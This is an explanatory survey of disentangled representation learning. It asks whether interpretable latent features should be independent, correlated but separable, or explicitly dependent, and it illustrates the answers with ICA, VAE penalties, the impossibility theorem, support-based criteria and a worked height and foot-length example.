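# Should interpretable latent features be independent of one another?

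## Independent, correlated and entangled features

A latent representation is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent an input, such as a photograph or a sentence. Researchers who want these lists to be readable try to make each number track one recognisable property of the thing described. They have mostly looked for properties that vary independently, but many properties are correlated. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager et al., 2020) gives the example of foot length and body height in pictures of people. The two tend to increase together across a population, but we can imagine a person's feet growing longer while their height stays the same. A model trained only on ordinary people may learn a single number for overall size. Should a readable description contain that one number, two correlated numbers, or two numbers and an account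 of how they are related?

### The basic terms

Each number in a representation is a latent. A factor of variation is a property of the thing being represented that can differ between examples, such as height or colour. A feature is a property that a latent or a direction in a network's activations tracks. Activations are the numbers a network computes on its way to an output. A salient feature is one that a person would notice and name. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) use different terms in *Position*, calling the number the feature and the property the "concept".

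Two features are statistically independent when knowing the value of one doesn't help predict the value of the other. In symbols, p(a, b) = p(a) × p(b) for every pair of values. Otherwise, the features are dependent. One may cause the other, or something else may influence both, as age and sex influence both height and foot length.

Correlation is a narrower idea. It measures how closely a straight line relates two quantities, on a scale from −1 to 1. Independent features always have zero correlation, but dependent features can have zero correlation too. Much of the literature uses "correlated" for any kind of dependence, and Träuble and colleagues say explicitly that they do.

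Mutual information picks up every kind of dependence. It is the average amount, in bits, by which learning one feature reduces uncertainty about the other, and it equals zero only when the two are independent:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Two features are range-independent when every combination of their extreme values occurs somewhere in the data, however rarely. The term comes from *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024). *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar condition, "factorized support", which covers all values and not only the extremes. Its example is a set of animal photographs in which cows mostly stand on grass and camels on sand. A cow on sand is unlikely but possible, so animal and background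 have factorized support even though they are far from independent. Independence guarantees factorized support, but the reverse is not true.

### Height and feet in a table

Suppose that people come in two heights and two foot lengths, in these invented proportions:

| | Long feet | Short feet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Short | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

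Half the people are tall and half have long feet. If the two features were independent, each of the four cells would hold 0.25. But knowing that someone is tall raises the probability of long feet from 0.5 to 0.8. If tall and long are scored as +1 and short as −1, the correlation is 0.6. The two matching cells contribute 2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25), about 0.54 bits, to the mutual information, and the two mixed cells subtract about 0.26, for a total of roughly 0.28 bits out of a possible 1. Height and foot length are therefore dependent. They are also range-independent, because all four combinations occur. Among a thousand photographs, about two hundred would show a tall person with short feet or a short person with long ones, which is evidence that tallness and long feet can each occur without the other.

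If both mixed cells are zero and the other two are 0.5 each, the mutual information rises to 1 bit, its maximum. The data then fit two accounts: people might have a height and a foot length that always match, or they might have a single property, size, that makes large people look both tall and long-footed. Both accounts generate the same photographs in the same proportions, so more data of this kind cannot favour either. The true factors are no longer identifiable, which means that the data and the assumptions do not determine them, even up to harmless changes such as relabelling.

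*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) defines the effective dimensionality of a set of factors as the number of factors minus the number of exact, independent constraints that relate them. It is two when the mixed cells are filled and one when they are empty. The paper's example is an electrical circuit described by temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature fixes resistance, and Ohm's law fixes voltage once current and resistance are known, so the four quantities have only two degrees of freedom. A thermostat that makes current tend to follow temperature correlates the two but doesn't reduce the degrees of freedom, because neither quantity becomes an exact function of the other.

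Joshi and colleagues add that a latent which tracks voltage is still correct, even though voltage is redundant, and that the right level of description depends on the task. The same holds for the people in the second table. A single latent for size describes every one of them perfectly. It is useless for the question of what a tall person with short feet would look like, and the answer to that has to come from outside the data: from anatomy, from labels, or from an intervention, which sets one variable from outside while leaving the other mechanisms alone. (Structural causal models, which write each variable as a function of its causes and some noise, give such questions an exact form.)

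Rare cases can thus have a disproportionate effect. Dorrell and colleagues studied networks whose units cannot go below zero and which keep their total activity and weights small. They compared two small datasets that differed by one data point in a corner of the range. Each unit of the optimal network tracked only one of the two variables when the point was included, but some units mixed both when it was left out.

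Even when every cell is filled, *disentanglement* researchers still have to choose between different ways of dividing the same variation into factors, and assuming independence can help them choose. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) gives the example of an object's position on a field, which can be described by two distances, along and across, or by a distance from the centre and an angle. If objects land uniformly over the field, the two distances are independent, which is a reason to prefer them. Without the independence assumption, there is no reason to treat either description as the true one unless another constraint takes its place. One possible constraint comes from *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025), which defines factors by how they act on the observed data, regardless of how often they occur together.

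### Two senses of "entanglement"

The word "entanglement" covers two largely unrelated situations. One is a defect in how a representation is laid out, where a single latent mixes several factors or a single factor is spread over several latents. For the scores of +1 and −1 in the first table, a clean code has one latent for height and one for foot length, while an entangled code might store their sum and their difference. No information is lost, since adding the two latents and halving the result gives the height, but neither latent alone gives everyone's height. A sum of zero fits both a tall person with short feet and a short person with long ones, and a difference of zero fits both a tall person with long feet and a short person with short ones. Joshi and colleagues call such a code linearly entangled.

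In this example, the two latents of the clean code have a correlation of 0.6, because height and foot length do, while the two latents of the entangled code have a correlation of zero. The entangled latents are still dependent, since the difference is zero exactly when the sum is not. But if height and foot length followed a joint bell curve and had the same spread, their sum and difference would be fully independent. A search for independent latents could then return the entangled code instead of the clean one, which has one latent per factor. Some readers might accept that result, since "overall size" and "small feet for one's height" are also intelligible properties, but the search was meant to find height and foot length.

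The other kind of entanglement comes from the data and remains even when each factor has its own latent. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, imagine a representation of fruit with one latent for shape and another for colour. If the shape latent indicates a banana, the colour is probably yellow, possibly green and hardly ever red. The shape latent carries information about colour because the two are correlated in fruit, even though the encoder has not mixed them. Beyazıt, Tuncel and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Representations with Informative Entanglements*, call this sort of dependence "informative entanglement", meaning a relation between salient features that helps a reader understand the data.

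Almudévar and Ortega propose a test that separates the two cases. It checks whether a latent still carries information about any other factor once the factor it is meant to track is fixed. In the height example, once a person is known to be tall, a clean height latent adds no information about their foot length, but the sum of height and foot length determines it exactly, removing the remaining 0.72 bits of uncertainty. To count as disentangled under Almudévar and Ortega's definition, a representation must pass this test, and each latent must also contain all the information the input provides about its own factor. Without the second requirement, a latent that is always zero would qualify.

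### What "disentangled" means

Researchers disagree on whether a disentangled representation must have independent latents. The aim of disentangling goes back at least to Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), who wanted learning systems to "identify and disentangle the underlying explanatory factors" behind sensory data. In *Representation Learning*, they thought it reasonable to assume that these factors have simple, typically linear dependencies, like those in physical laws. Later definitions were often stricter. In their survey *Disentangled Representation Learning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) trace to Bengio a definition that calls for "distinct, independent and informative" factors. They find that most methods follow this definition, while a smaller group that models causes drops the independence requirement. *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) also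 took independence to be the usual meaning, and objected that such simple representations cannot capture data with richer structure.

The same latents can count as disentangled under one definition but not under another. Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, requires the distribution of the generated data to split into a product of independent one-dimensional parts, each controlled by its own latent. Separate latents for height and foot length, correlated at 0.6, fail that requirement but satisfy the definition that Roth and colleagues use, which requires only a one-to-one match between factors and latents. In their view, the standard methods conflate disentanglement with independence. Träuble and colleagues also leave independence out of their definition.

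In *Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective*, Wang and Yao (2024) try to reconcile the two views by dividing latents into two levels. Latents for basic properties, such as an apple's colour and shape, belong to an "atomic" level and should be independent, while those for concepts built from these properties, such as "apple", need not be. The proposal handles composite concepts well enough, but it is less helpful for height and foot length, which both seem atomic yet are correlated. The colour and shape of real fruit raise the same doubt.

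### Three kinds of model

Most of the evidence comes from three kinds of model, and they differ in where, if anywhere, independence enters.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks. The encoder turns an input x into a probability distribution over latents z, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from a sample of z. Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

where the first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second charges a price for the distance between the encoder's distribution, q(z|x), and a fixed reference distribution p(z), called the prior. The usual prior is a standard bell curve for every latent, with no dependence between latents, so the price pushes the representation towards independence. Several later methods push harder, with explicit independence penalties.

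A generative adversarial network (GAN) also has two parts, trained against each other. A generator turns a list of random numbers into an artificial example, and a discriminator learns to distinguish artificial examples from real ones. Nothing in this training gives any particular number in the list a readable meaning. A variant called InfoGAN therefore divides the list into a short code and leftover noise, and adds a reward for mutual information between the code and the output, so that changes in the code can be recovered from the output. Beyazıt and colleagues point out that this reward does not by itself make the features independent of one another.

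A sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually takes as its input the activations of another trained network, often a language model. It approximates a vector of activations x as Wz + b, where the columns of W are a large learned dictionary of directions, b is a constant offset and most entries of z, the latents, are zero. The dictionary usually holds more directions than x has dimensions, in keeping with the superposition hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of z, though another version instead keeps the K largest latents and zeroes the rest. The latents often match something a person can name, such as text in Arabic, as Peng and colleagues recount. The loss has no term for independence, but the sparsity penalty still restricts how latents can behave jointly. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality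 Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives one such restriction, which is that in an optimal dictionary no latent switches on only when another is already on.

### Three answers

Those who favour independent factors hold that an interpretable representation should divide the data into features that carry no information about one another. Those who favour separable factors want one latent per factor and allow the latents to be as correlated as the factors are. Those who favour explicit dependence want the representation to include the relationships between features as well as the features themselves. They argue that a reader who sees height and foot length as two unconnected numbers misses the fact that taller people tend to have longer feet.

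## The case for independent factors

The search for independent factors grew out of work on efficient codes. In 1989 Horace Barlow, T. P. Kaushal and G. J. Mitchison proposed encoding each input as a string of binary digits, without losing information, using the code that minimizes the sum of the digits' entropies. A digit's entropy is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits. This sum is always at least the entropy of the whole string, and the two are equal only when the digits are independent. The entropy of the whole string is the same for every lossless code, so a code with a smaller sum has less dependence between its digits. A code whose digits are fully independent is called a factorial code.

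In the first table of heights and feet, a digit for height and a digit for foot length have 1 bit of entropy each, but together they hold only 1.72 bits because they share 0.28. The foot-length digit can be replaced with one that records whether a person's feet match their height. This new digit is independent of height, because four in five tall people and four in five short people have matching feet. It has 0.72 bits of entropy, so the sum of the two digits' entropies falls from 2 bits to 1.72, the lowest possible, and the two digits still determine a person's foot length. But a code with one digit for foot length and one for the match has the same total, so Barlow's criterion gives no reason to prefer either code.

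In 1992, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed predictability minimisation, which pursues the same goal through a contest between an encoder and a set of predictors. Each latent has a predictor that learns to predict its value from all the other latents, while the encoder learns to make the latents as hard to predict as possible. At the optimum, the other latents are no help in predicting any one of them, and the code is factorial.

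### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA), which dates from the mid-1980s, applies the idea to mixed signals. Suppose two people talk at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, so the recordings are x = As, where s holds the voices and A the unknown weights. ICA recovers s and A from x alone if the sources are independent and at most one of them has a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution.

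ICA usually starts by centring the data and "whitening" it, or rescaling it so that the signals are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The only unknown left is then a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Correlation can't identify this rotation, because whitened data stays uncorrelated however it is rotated. ICA therefore looks for the rotation that makes each output as unlike a bell curve as possible. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent quantities is usually closer to a bell curve than the quantities themselves, so the least bell-shaped outputs should be the unmixed sources.

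Two independent sources that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability form the four corners of a square when plotted against each other. If we turn the square by 45 degrees, each coordinate takes the values −1.41, 0 and 1.41 with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, so its distribution already has the central hump of a bell curve. Its excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve, rises from −2 to −1. It returns to −2 only at the original axes, which identifies the sources except for their order, sign and scale.

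Independence cannot identify the original sources when two of them are Gaussian. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the centre. The cloud of points therefore looks the same after any rotation, so every pair of perpendicular axes gives two independent signals, and no statistic can pick out the true pair. A single Gaussian source can still be identified, because the axes of the other sources can be found and only one direction is left for it.

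### Penalties on dependence

Neural networks mix factors in more complicated ways than microphones do, and most deep-learning methods have worked by adding pressure towards independence to a variational autoencoder. Higgins and colleagues introduced the β-VAE in 2016. It multiplies the second term of the VAE objective by a number β greater than 1:

E[log p(x|z)] − β × KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, explain why raising β in a β-VAE makes reconstructions worse. Averaged over the dataset, the penalty that β multiplies is the sum of two terms. The first is the mutual information between the latents and the data, and the second is the distance between q(z), the distribution of latents over the whole dataset, and the independent prior. A larger β therefore pushes the latents towards independence but also removes information about the image.

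Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE leaves the ordinary VAE objective alone and subtracts a separate penalty on the total correlation of the latents:

TC(z) = KL( q(z) ‖ q(z₁) × q(z₂) × … × q(z_d) )

Total correlation is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of the latents and the product of their individual distributions. It is zero exactly when all the latents are independent, and for two latents it equals their mutual information. For two Gaussian latents with correlation ρ, a formula in *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) reduces to −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), which is about 0.32 bits when ρ = 0.6.

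Computing the total correlation directly would take a pass through the entire dataset at every evaluation. Kim and Mnih avoid this with a permutation trick:

1. Encode a batch of images (they used 64) and draw one list of latents for each. Written under one another, the lists form a table with a row for each image and a column for each latent.
2. Encode another batch in the same way, then shuffle every column of its table separately. Each column keeps its values, but each row now combines latents from different images.
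3. Train a discriminator network to estimate D(z), the probability that a row comes from an unshuffled table.
4. Average log[D(z) / (1 − D(z))] over unshuffled rows. The result estimates the total correlation.
5. Adjust the encoder and decoder to lower this estimate while still reconstructing the images, and repeat with new batches.

*Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement* (2019), which borrows the technique, describes the shuffled rows as having the same marginal statistics as the real ones but broken joint statistics. In the height and feet example, 80% of the real rows match (tall with long, short with short), but only 50% of the shuffled ones do. Tall people with long feet make up 0.4 of the real rows and 0.25 of the shuffled ones, so an ideal discriminator gives such a row a log-ratio of log₂(0.4/0.25), about 0.68. A mixed row gets log₂(0.1/0.25), about −1.32. The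 average over real rows is 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32, or 0.28 bits, which is the mutual information calculated earlier. If the latents were independent, shuffling would not change the distribution of rows, and the discriminator could only guess. In practice the discriminator underestimated the total correlation throughout training, but the true value still fell, and it fell further when the penalty was larger.

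The β-TCVAE, introduced in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), penalises the same quantity, total correlation, without a discriminator. It splits the VAE's penalty into three parts: the information that the latents carry about the data, the total correlation, and the distance of each latent from its own prior. It gives a larger weight only to the total correlation, which it estimates from each batch using a weighted formula. This estimate is biased.

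Both methods improved on the β-VAE. On 737,280 images of simple two-dimensional shapes, FactorVAE's best average disentanglement score was about 0.82, against 0.73 for the β-VAE at a similar reconstruction error. Neither FactorVAE nor the β-VAE could reliably separate shape from the other factors. Chen and colleagues found that lower total correlation was associated with higher scores on their own measure, the mutual information gap. For each factor, this measure takes the information that the most informative latent carries about the factor, subtracts the information that the second most informative latent carries, and divides the difference by the factor's entropy.

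The tests suited methods that look for independent factors. Joshi and colleagues point out that the standard benchmarks sample every factor independently. The mutual information gap also favours independent factors. A perfectly clean code for the people in the table, with one latent for height and one for foot length, would score only 0.72 out of 1, because each latent carries 0.28 bits about the other factor. Kim and Mnih acknowledged this limit, calling their definition of disentanglement simplistic because it allows no correlations or hierarchies among factors. They defended it as a first milestone that nobody had yet reached robustly.

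### What independence is needed for

Chen and colleagues wrote that many researchers saw a factorial representation as a good starting point, because it condenses information into a compact and often meaningful form. Compactness does require independence, since any dependence between latents means that the code stores some information twice. But the most compact code may not use the features that people would name. The factorial code in the example has a digit for whether feet match height but none for foot length.

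Another argument is that a person should be able to interpret one latent without looking at the rest. If this means that changing a latent changes one property of the decoded image, separate coding is enough, even for properties as correlated as height and foot length. But independence also makes latents easier to name, which people often do by looking at the examples with the highest values. Because height and foot length are correlated, the tallest people in a dataset also tend to have long feet, and someone who sees only their pictures might reasonably label the height latent "large feet" or "overall size". If the factors are independent, examples with high and low values of a latent differ systematically only in the property it codes.

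A third benefit is that a model that has learned colour and shape separately should be able to produce combinations it has never seen. This recombination requires separate latents and a decoder that can use them together, but the latents need not be independent. Independence helps when someone wants new examples in realistic proportions, because they can then draw each latent separately. Height and foot length are not independent, so drawing them separately would give half the people feet that don't match their height, when the true share is a fifth. Even disentangled latents don't guarantee recombination. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* reports that networks given such latents mixed them again in later layers and relied on memorised examples. The networks recombined factors well only after changes to the architecture or the training data forced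 them to render each factor in pixel space.

The most influential argument for making independence a training target is that it requires no labels. Kim and Mnih observe that labels are expensive, that people assign them inconsistently, and that labellers may leave out factors they find hard to identify. Researchers can measure dependence between latents without knowing what the latents represent. A preference for coding factors separately doesn't by itself provide a label-free target, because checking that a latent tracks height, for example, requires knowing people's heights. This argument therefore relies on independence more than the others do, and it works only if training for independence leads to the right factors.

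### The impossibility theorem

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that independence alone can't identify the interpretable latents. Given two or more independent latents whose distribution has a density, there are infinitely many reversible ways to transform them so that every new latent depends on every old one while the joint distribution stays exactly the same. So the new latents are independent too.

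The proof constructs such a transformation. It replaces each latent by its rank, the share of values below it, and then replaces each rank by the point on a standard bell curve that has the same rank. The latents are now independent Gaussians, and as in linear ICA, a rotation leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The proof rotates them so that each new coordinate mixes all the old ones, then reverses the first two steps to restore the original distributions.

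For instance, two latents spread evenly between 0 and 1 might have values 0.50 and 0.84. Converted to a standard bell curve, these become 0 and 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives 0.71 and 0.71, and converting back gives 0.76 and 0.76. If the first original latent then rises to 0.84 and the second stays the same, the new pair becomes 0.92 and 0.50, so changing one factor has moved both new latents. A decoder that undoes the transformation before drawing the picture produces the same images as the original decoder. The total correlation is zero for both pairs of latents, so neither the images nor the penalty provides a reason to prefer the original pair.

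ICA avoids this problem because linear mixing cannot turn a non-Gaussian source into a Gaussian one. A neural network can change the distribution of each source separately before mixing, so the distributions can no longer be used to identify the axes. Hyvärinen and Pajunen had obtained similar results for nonlinear ICA in 1999. The later work added an explicit construction of latents that are completely entangled in the sense that disentanglement researchers care about.

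Locatello and colleagues also tested the methods in practice by training more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets. They used six methods, including the β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, and ran each at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds for each setting. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. Differences between seeds were often large enough for a model with a poor setting to outscore one with a good setting.

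A user without labels cannot reliably tell which run disentangled the factors well. None of the reconstruction error, the training objective or the estimated total correlation consistently predicted the disentanglement scores. Settings that did well on one dataset matched or beat a randomly chosen model on another dataset only 59% of the time, even with the same measure of disentanglement. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that the measures do not always agree.

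The penalties did not even make the latents independent in the form that researchers usually use, which is the mean of the encoder's distribution. The penalty applies to random samples from that distribution. Stronger penalties generally lowered the total correlation of the samples but raised that of the means, except in a method that penalises correlation between the means directly. Representations with higher disentanglement scores also did not reliably help later models learn from fewer examples, although Locatello and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, since few of their models had disentangled the factors well.

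### Added assumptions and weak labels

The theorem by Locatello and colleagues covers only what independence can do without help from other structure in the data. Real data have such structure, and a method can exploit it, so they did not conclude that disentanglement is hopeless. They asked researchers to state their inductive biases, the built-in assumptions that lead a method to prefer some solutions over others, and to consider weak supervision, which provides partial information rather than full labels. For example, if an object in a video moves between two frames but keeps its colour, a latent that mixes position with colour will change, while one that encodes only colour won't. Matthes and colleagues list the main additions researchers have tried since: the order of events in time, auxiliary variables, several views of the same scene, and interventions.

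Auxiliary variables also change the independence assumption. The identifiable VAE, or iVAE, assumes that the latents are independent once some observed variable, such as a person's age, is known. They can still be correlated across the population, because age may affect several of them. According to *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* (2026), the iVAE identifies the latents up to a linear transformation and a rescaling of each one. This leaves much less ambiguity than the theorem allows, but a linear transformation can still mix factors.

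VAEs have a bias that helps disentanglement. Their encoders usually add noise to each latent separately, and other researchers had proved that this favours latents whose small changes alter the image in perpendicular directions. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* tested how much this matters by giving a β-VAE a more flexible kind of noise, which removes the bias but keeps the pressure towards independence. On a benchmark of three-dimensional shapes, one standard disentanglement score fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on average over ten seeds. On a two-dimensional benchmark it fell from 0.19 to 0.10. If independence had been the main cause of disentanglement, the more flexible model should have scored higher, since it can match the independent prior more closely. The same paper proves that the factors can be identified if they are independent, at most one is Gaussian and their effects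 are perpendicular, under some technical conditions on smoothness. Independence can therefore still be part of a guarantee, but the rotation in Locatello and colleagues' proof shows why it must be combined with another condition.

### Independence in 2025 and 2026

The penalties of 2016 to 2018 now serve mainly as baselines, and recent work on images often begins by criticising them. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) still describes independence as the dominant paradigm, but objects that real factors often cause one another. *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* calls exact independence "the wrong objective" when the known variables behind the data are correlated. In *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, Jung, Lee and Hong (2025)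 argue that practitioners must redesign their objectives or architectures whenever new factors break an assumption such as independence, and propose a bias based on how factors combine. Emerson, Myers and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disentanglement by Prediction* that a penalty on the distribution of latents gives no way to predict how the latents should move when a factor changes.

Linear ICA has returned as a step applied after training. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) trained plain autoencoders with no independence penalty, then ran ICA on their latents. Their theory covers data whose true factors are independent and non-Gaussian, and whose images change roughly in proportion to the factors. The autoencoder can then recover the factors up to an approximate rotation, and ICA finds the rotation. Averaged over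 four datasets, the combination scored 0.65 on how far each latent carries a single factor, against 0.59 for the β-VAE and 0.58 for the β-TCVAE. Without ICA, the autoencoder scored 0.39. The β-TCVAE did better on the one dataset of real photographs, 0.51 to 0.44. The researchers used labels to choose the best settings in all these comparisons, so the results don't show how to pick a good model without labels.

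Nelson and colleagues also applied ICA to a large model of cell images, where differences between laboratory batches can hide the effects of altering a gene. For each of six genes, they trained classifiers to detect the alteration and tested them on batches left out of training. ICA improved on whitening alone for all six. For one gene, the score rose from 0.724 to 0.749 (0.5 is chance), while a random rotation gave 0.725, so the gain must come from the particular axes ICA found. Independence is also easier to defend here, since careful experimenters try to keep differences between batches unrelated to the biology.

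ICA can give a first look at a language model's features with less compute than a sparse autoencoder. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, argue that earlier researchers underrated it partly because standard software often fails on language-model activations. With one million activations from each layer of GPT-2 Small, a basic version gave acceptable results for 2 of the 12 layers. Their version, which also accepts a fit when a few components have not converged, gave acceptable results for 10. Across three models, their components were competitive with public sparse autoencoders when a simple classifier used a few latents to detect a concept. ICA was better at disrupting one concept while leaving others alone, provided that only a small or moderate number of components were changed. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) applied ICA to a model that handles both images and text, and found components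 for particular objects, parts of objects and positions in the image.

These findings support looking for directions that are far from Gaussian, but they are weaker evidence that the features themselves are independent. Whitening makes ICA's outputs uncorrelated whatever the features are like, and the later rotation only makes them as non-Gaussian as the data allow. Liu and Han's explanation is that a readable direction tends to respond strongly to a small share of the text, which makes its distribution non-Gaussian. Such a direction can still depend strongly on others.

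## The case for factors that are separable but correlated

Most researchers who pursued independence wanted it as a way to give each factor its own latent. Those who favour separable factors share that aim but don't require the latents to be independent. This raises the questions of why correlated factors are worth separating and what can identify them if independence doesn't.

### Why not a single latent for size?

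Träuble and colleagues give three reasons for separating factors that are correlated in the training data. One is that the correlation may change. If a model learns only from people of one sex and a narrow age range, height and foot length may be related differently in the next group it is used on. Separate latents for height and foot length keep their meanings in the new group, while a single size latent may not. Requiring independent latents wouldn't help, because whether latents are independent depends on the population. The digit that records whether feet match height is independent of height only because feet match height equally often in tall and short people. In a population where they match for 90% of tall people and 60% of short people, the digit depends on height.

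Users may also want to change one factor alone, for instance to picture the same person with longer feet. This requires a separate latent for each factor, but the latents can be correlated.

The last reason is fairness. A decision-maker can leave out the latent for a protected attribute such as sex, but this doesn't guarantee equal outcomes for men and women, because height still carries information about sex. Guaranteeing equal outcomes would require inputs that are independent of sex, though those inputs could still correlate with one another. None of the three reasons therefore requires all the latents to be mutually independent. Träuble and colleagues also prove that a model with an independent prior can match correlated data exactly only if its latents are entangled.

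### Factors that do not cause one another

Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, replace independence with a condition on causes. Their structural causal model has a hidden common cause C, factors G₁ to G_K, and an observation X:

G_i = f_i(C, N_i) for each factor
X = g(G₁, …, G_K, N_x)

The N terms are independent noise. No factor appears in another factor's equation, so changing one does not change the others, but C can make them correlated. Suter and colleagues give the example of objects from a 3D printer that can make certain shapes only in some colours. Shape and colour are then correlated among the printed objects, although neither causes the other.

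In the table of heights and feet, for example, 80% of people with long feet are tall. If an intervention gave everyone long feet, the share of tall people would stay at 50%, because longer feet don't make anyone taller. In symbols, p(tall | long feet) = 0.8 but p(tall | do(long feet)) = 0.5, where "do" marks an intervention.

Suter and colleagues turn this into a test of an encoder. They hold one factor fixed, change the others, and measure how far the average value of the matching latent moves. If the latent is robust, the average doesn't move. The test doesn't require real interventions, because we can reweight ordinary labelled data to imitate them. For instance, to imitate giving everyone long feet, we would average over pictures of people with long feet, weighting tall and short people equally. The definition doesn't cover pairs such as age and height, where one factor causes the other.

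### Independent support

A test that needs labels can't guide training without them, so Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, looked for a consequence of Suter and colleagues' condition that can be checked in unlabelled data. They assume that the common cause can make a factor's values rare but never impossible. Under this assumption, if factors don't cause one another, every combination of their values is possible. Wang and Jordan call this property independent support, and Roth and colleagues, who reached it separately, call it factorized support.

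Wang and Jordan use a small example to show why the condition can expose mixed latents. One factor ranges from 1 to 2 and another from 0 to 2, with every combination possible. The mixed latents are their sum and difference. If the sum is 4, both factors must be 2, so the difference must be 0. If the sum is 1, the difference must be 1. The possible differences depend on the sum, so the mixed latents fail the condition. On a scatter plot, the original factors fill a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, while the mixed latents fill a tilted shape.

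They also prove that, among representations carrying the same information, at most one has independent support, apart from reordering or rescaling the latents. The proof needs bounded latents and several restrictions on how one representation maps to another. The restrictions matter because other researchers found a counterexample to an earlier version of the theorem. Boundedness matters because, if height and foot length followed an unbounded joint bell curve, any pair of values would be possible both for the clean latents and for their sum and difference, so both representations would have the same support.

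To test the idea, Wang and Jordan selected images from four datasets so that the true factors had correlations above 0.8. They made entangled versions by mixing the factors with random polynomials, then checked whether various scores could be used to identify the original. Their score, the distance between the actual support and the full rectangle, identified the original in 89% to 99.8% of pairs. Total correlation did so in 86% of pairs on one dataset but only 7% to 16% on the other three, compared with 50% for guessing. On those three datasets, the mixed latents were usually less dependent than the true factors, so choosing the more independent version would usually have meant choosing the mixed one.

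Roth and colleagues use a similar distance as a training penalty:

1. Encode a batch of images.
2. For each pair of latents, list every combination of the values that occur in the batch, even if the two values come from different images.
3. Find the distance from each combination to the nearest one that an image in the batch actually has.
4. Keep the largest distance for each pair of latents, and add these up over all pairs.

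Training lowers this total together with the reconstruction error, because the encoder could otherwise make the penalty zero by mapping every image to the same point. For the people in the table, the clean code has a penalty of zero, since all four combinations occur. The sum and difference each take the values −2, 0 and 2, but nobody has 2 for both. The nearest combination that does occur is 2 away, so the mixed code has a penalty of 2.

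Roth and colleagues compare latents in pairs because it may be too much to assume that every combination of many factors is possible, and no realistic dataset could contain them all. They trained models on images with artificial correlations and tested them on uncorrelated images. These are the median disentanglement scores, out of 100, on a dataset of three-dimensional shapes:

| Method | No correlation | Three correlated pairs | One factor correlated with all others |
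|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 70.7 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| Support penalty alone | 78.3 | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| β-VAE with support penalty | 91.2 | 47.9 | 63.5 |

The penalty helped in every column, but correlation still lowered scores a lot. On two-dimensional shapes, a single correlated pair lowered the combined method's score from 49.9 to 19.7. One possible reason is that the data didn't cover the full range of combinations that was possible in theory. With both factors scaled from 0 to 1, the formula for the correlated pairs makes a combination of 0 and 1 about e⁻⁵⁰ times as likely as two 0s or two 1s, so no dataset would contain it.

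### Factors as separate transformations

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) defines factors by the ways the world can change. Its example is an object on a grid that can move horizontally, move vertically or change colour along a circle of hues. An object that leaves the grid on one side reappears on the other, so every move is always possible and can be undone. These transformations form a mathematical group, which splits into three subgroups, for horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes. A representation is disentangled with respect to this split if it has a separate part for each subgroup, which the other subgroups leave unchanged.

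For a grid with N columns, N rows and N colours, one such representation is

f(x, y, c) = (e^(2πix/N), e^(2πiy/N), e^(2πic/N))

Each of the three entries is a point on a circle. Moving the object one step to the right turns the first point by 1/N of a full circle and doesn't move the other two. The definition doesn't depend on how often colors and positions occur together, so the representation would still qualify even if red objects were nearly always on the left.

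The definition also rules out some separations that look natural. Turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then about another gives a different result from making the same turns in reverse order. Rotations in three dimensions therefore don't split into three separate subgroups, and Higgins and colleagues conclude that rotations about all three axes must share one part of the representation.

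Higgins and colleagues assume that a useful division of the group into subgroups is already given. The same group may also divide into subgroups that mix colour with position, and their account doesn't include a method for choosing the right division. They suggest that an agent could discover one by acting and observing what stays the same. A follow-up, *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019), makes the stronger claim that such interaction is necessary.

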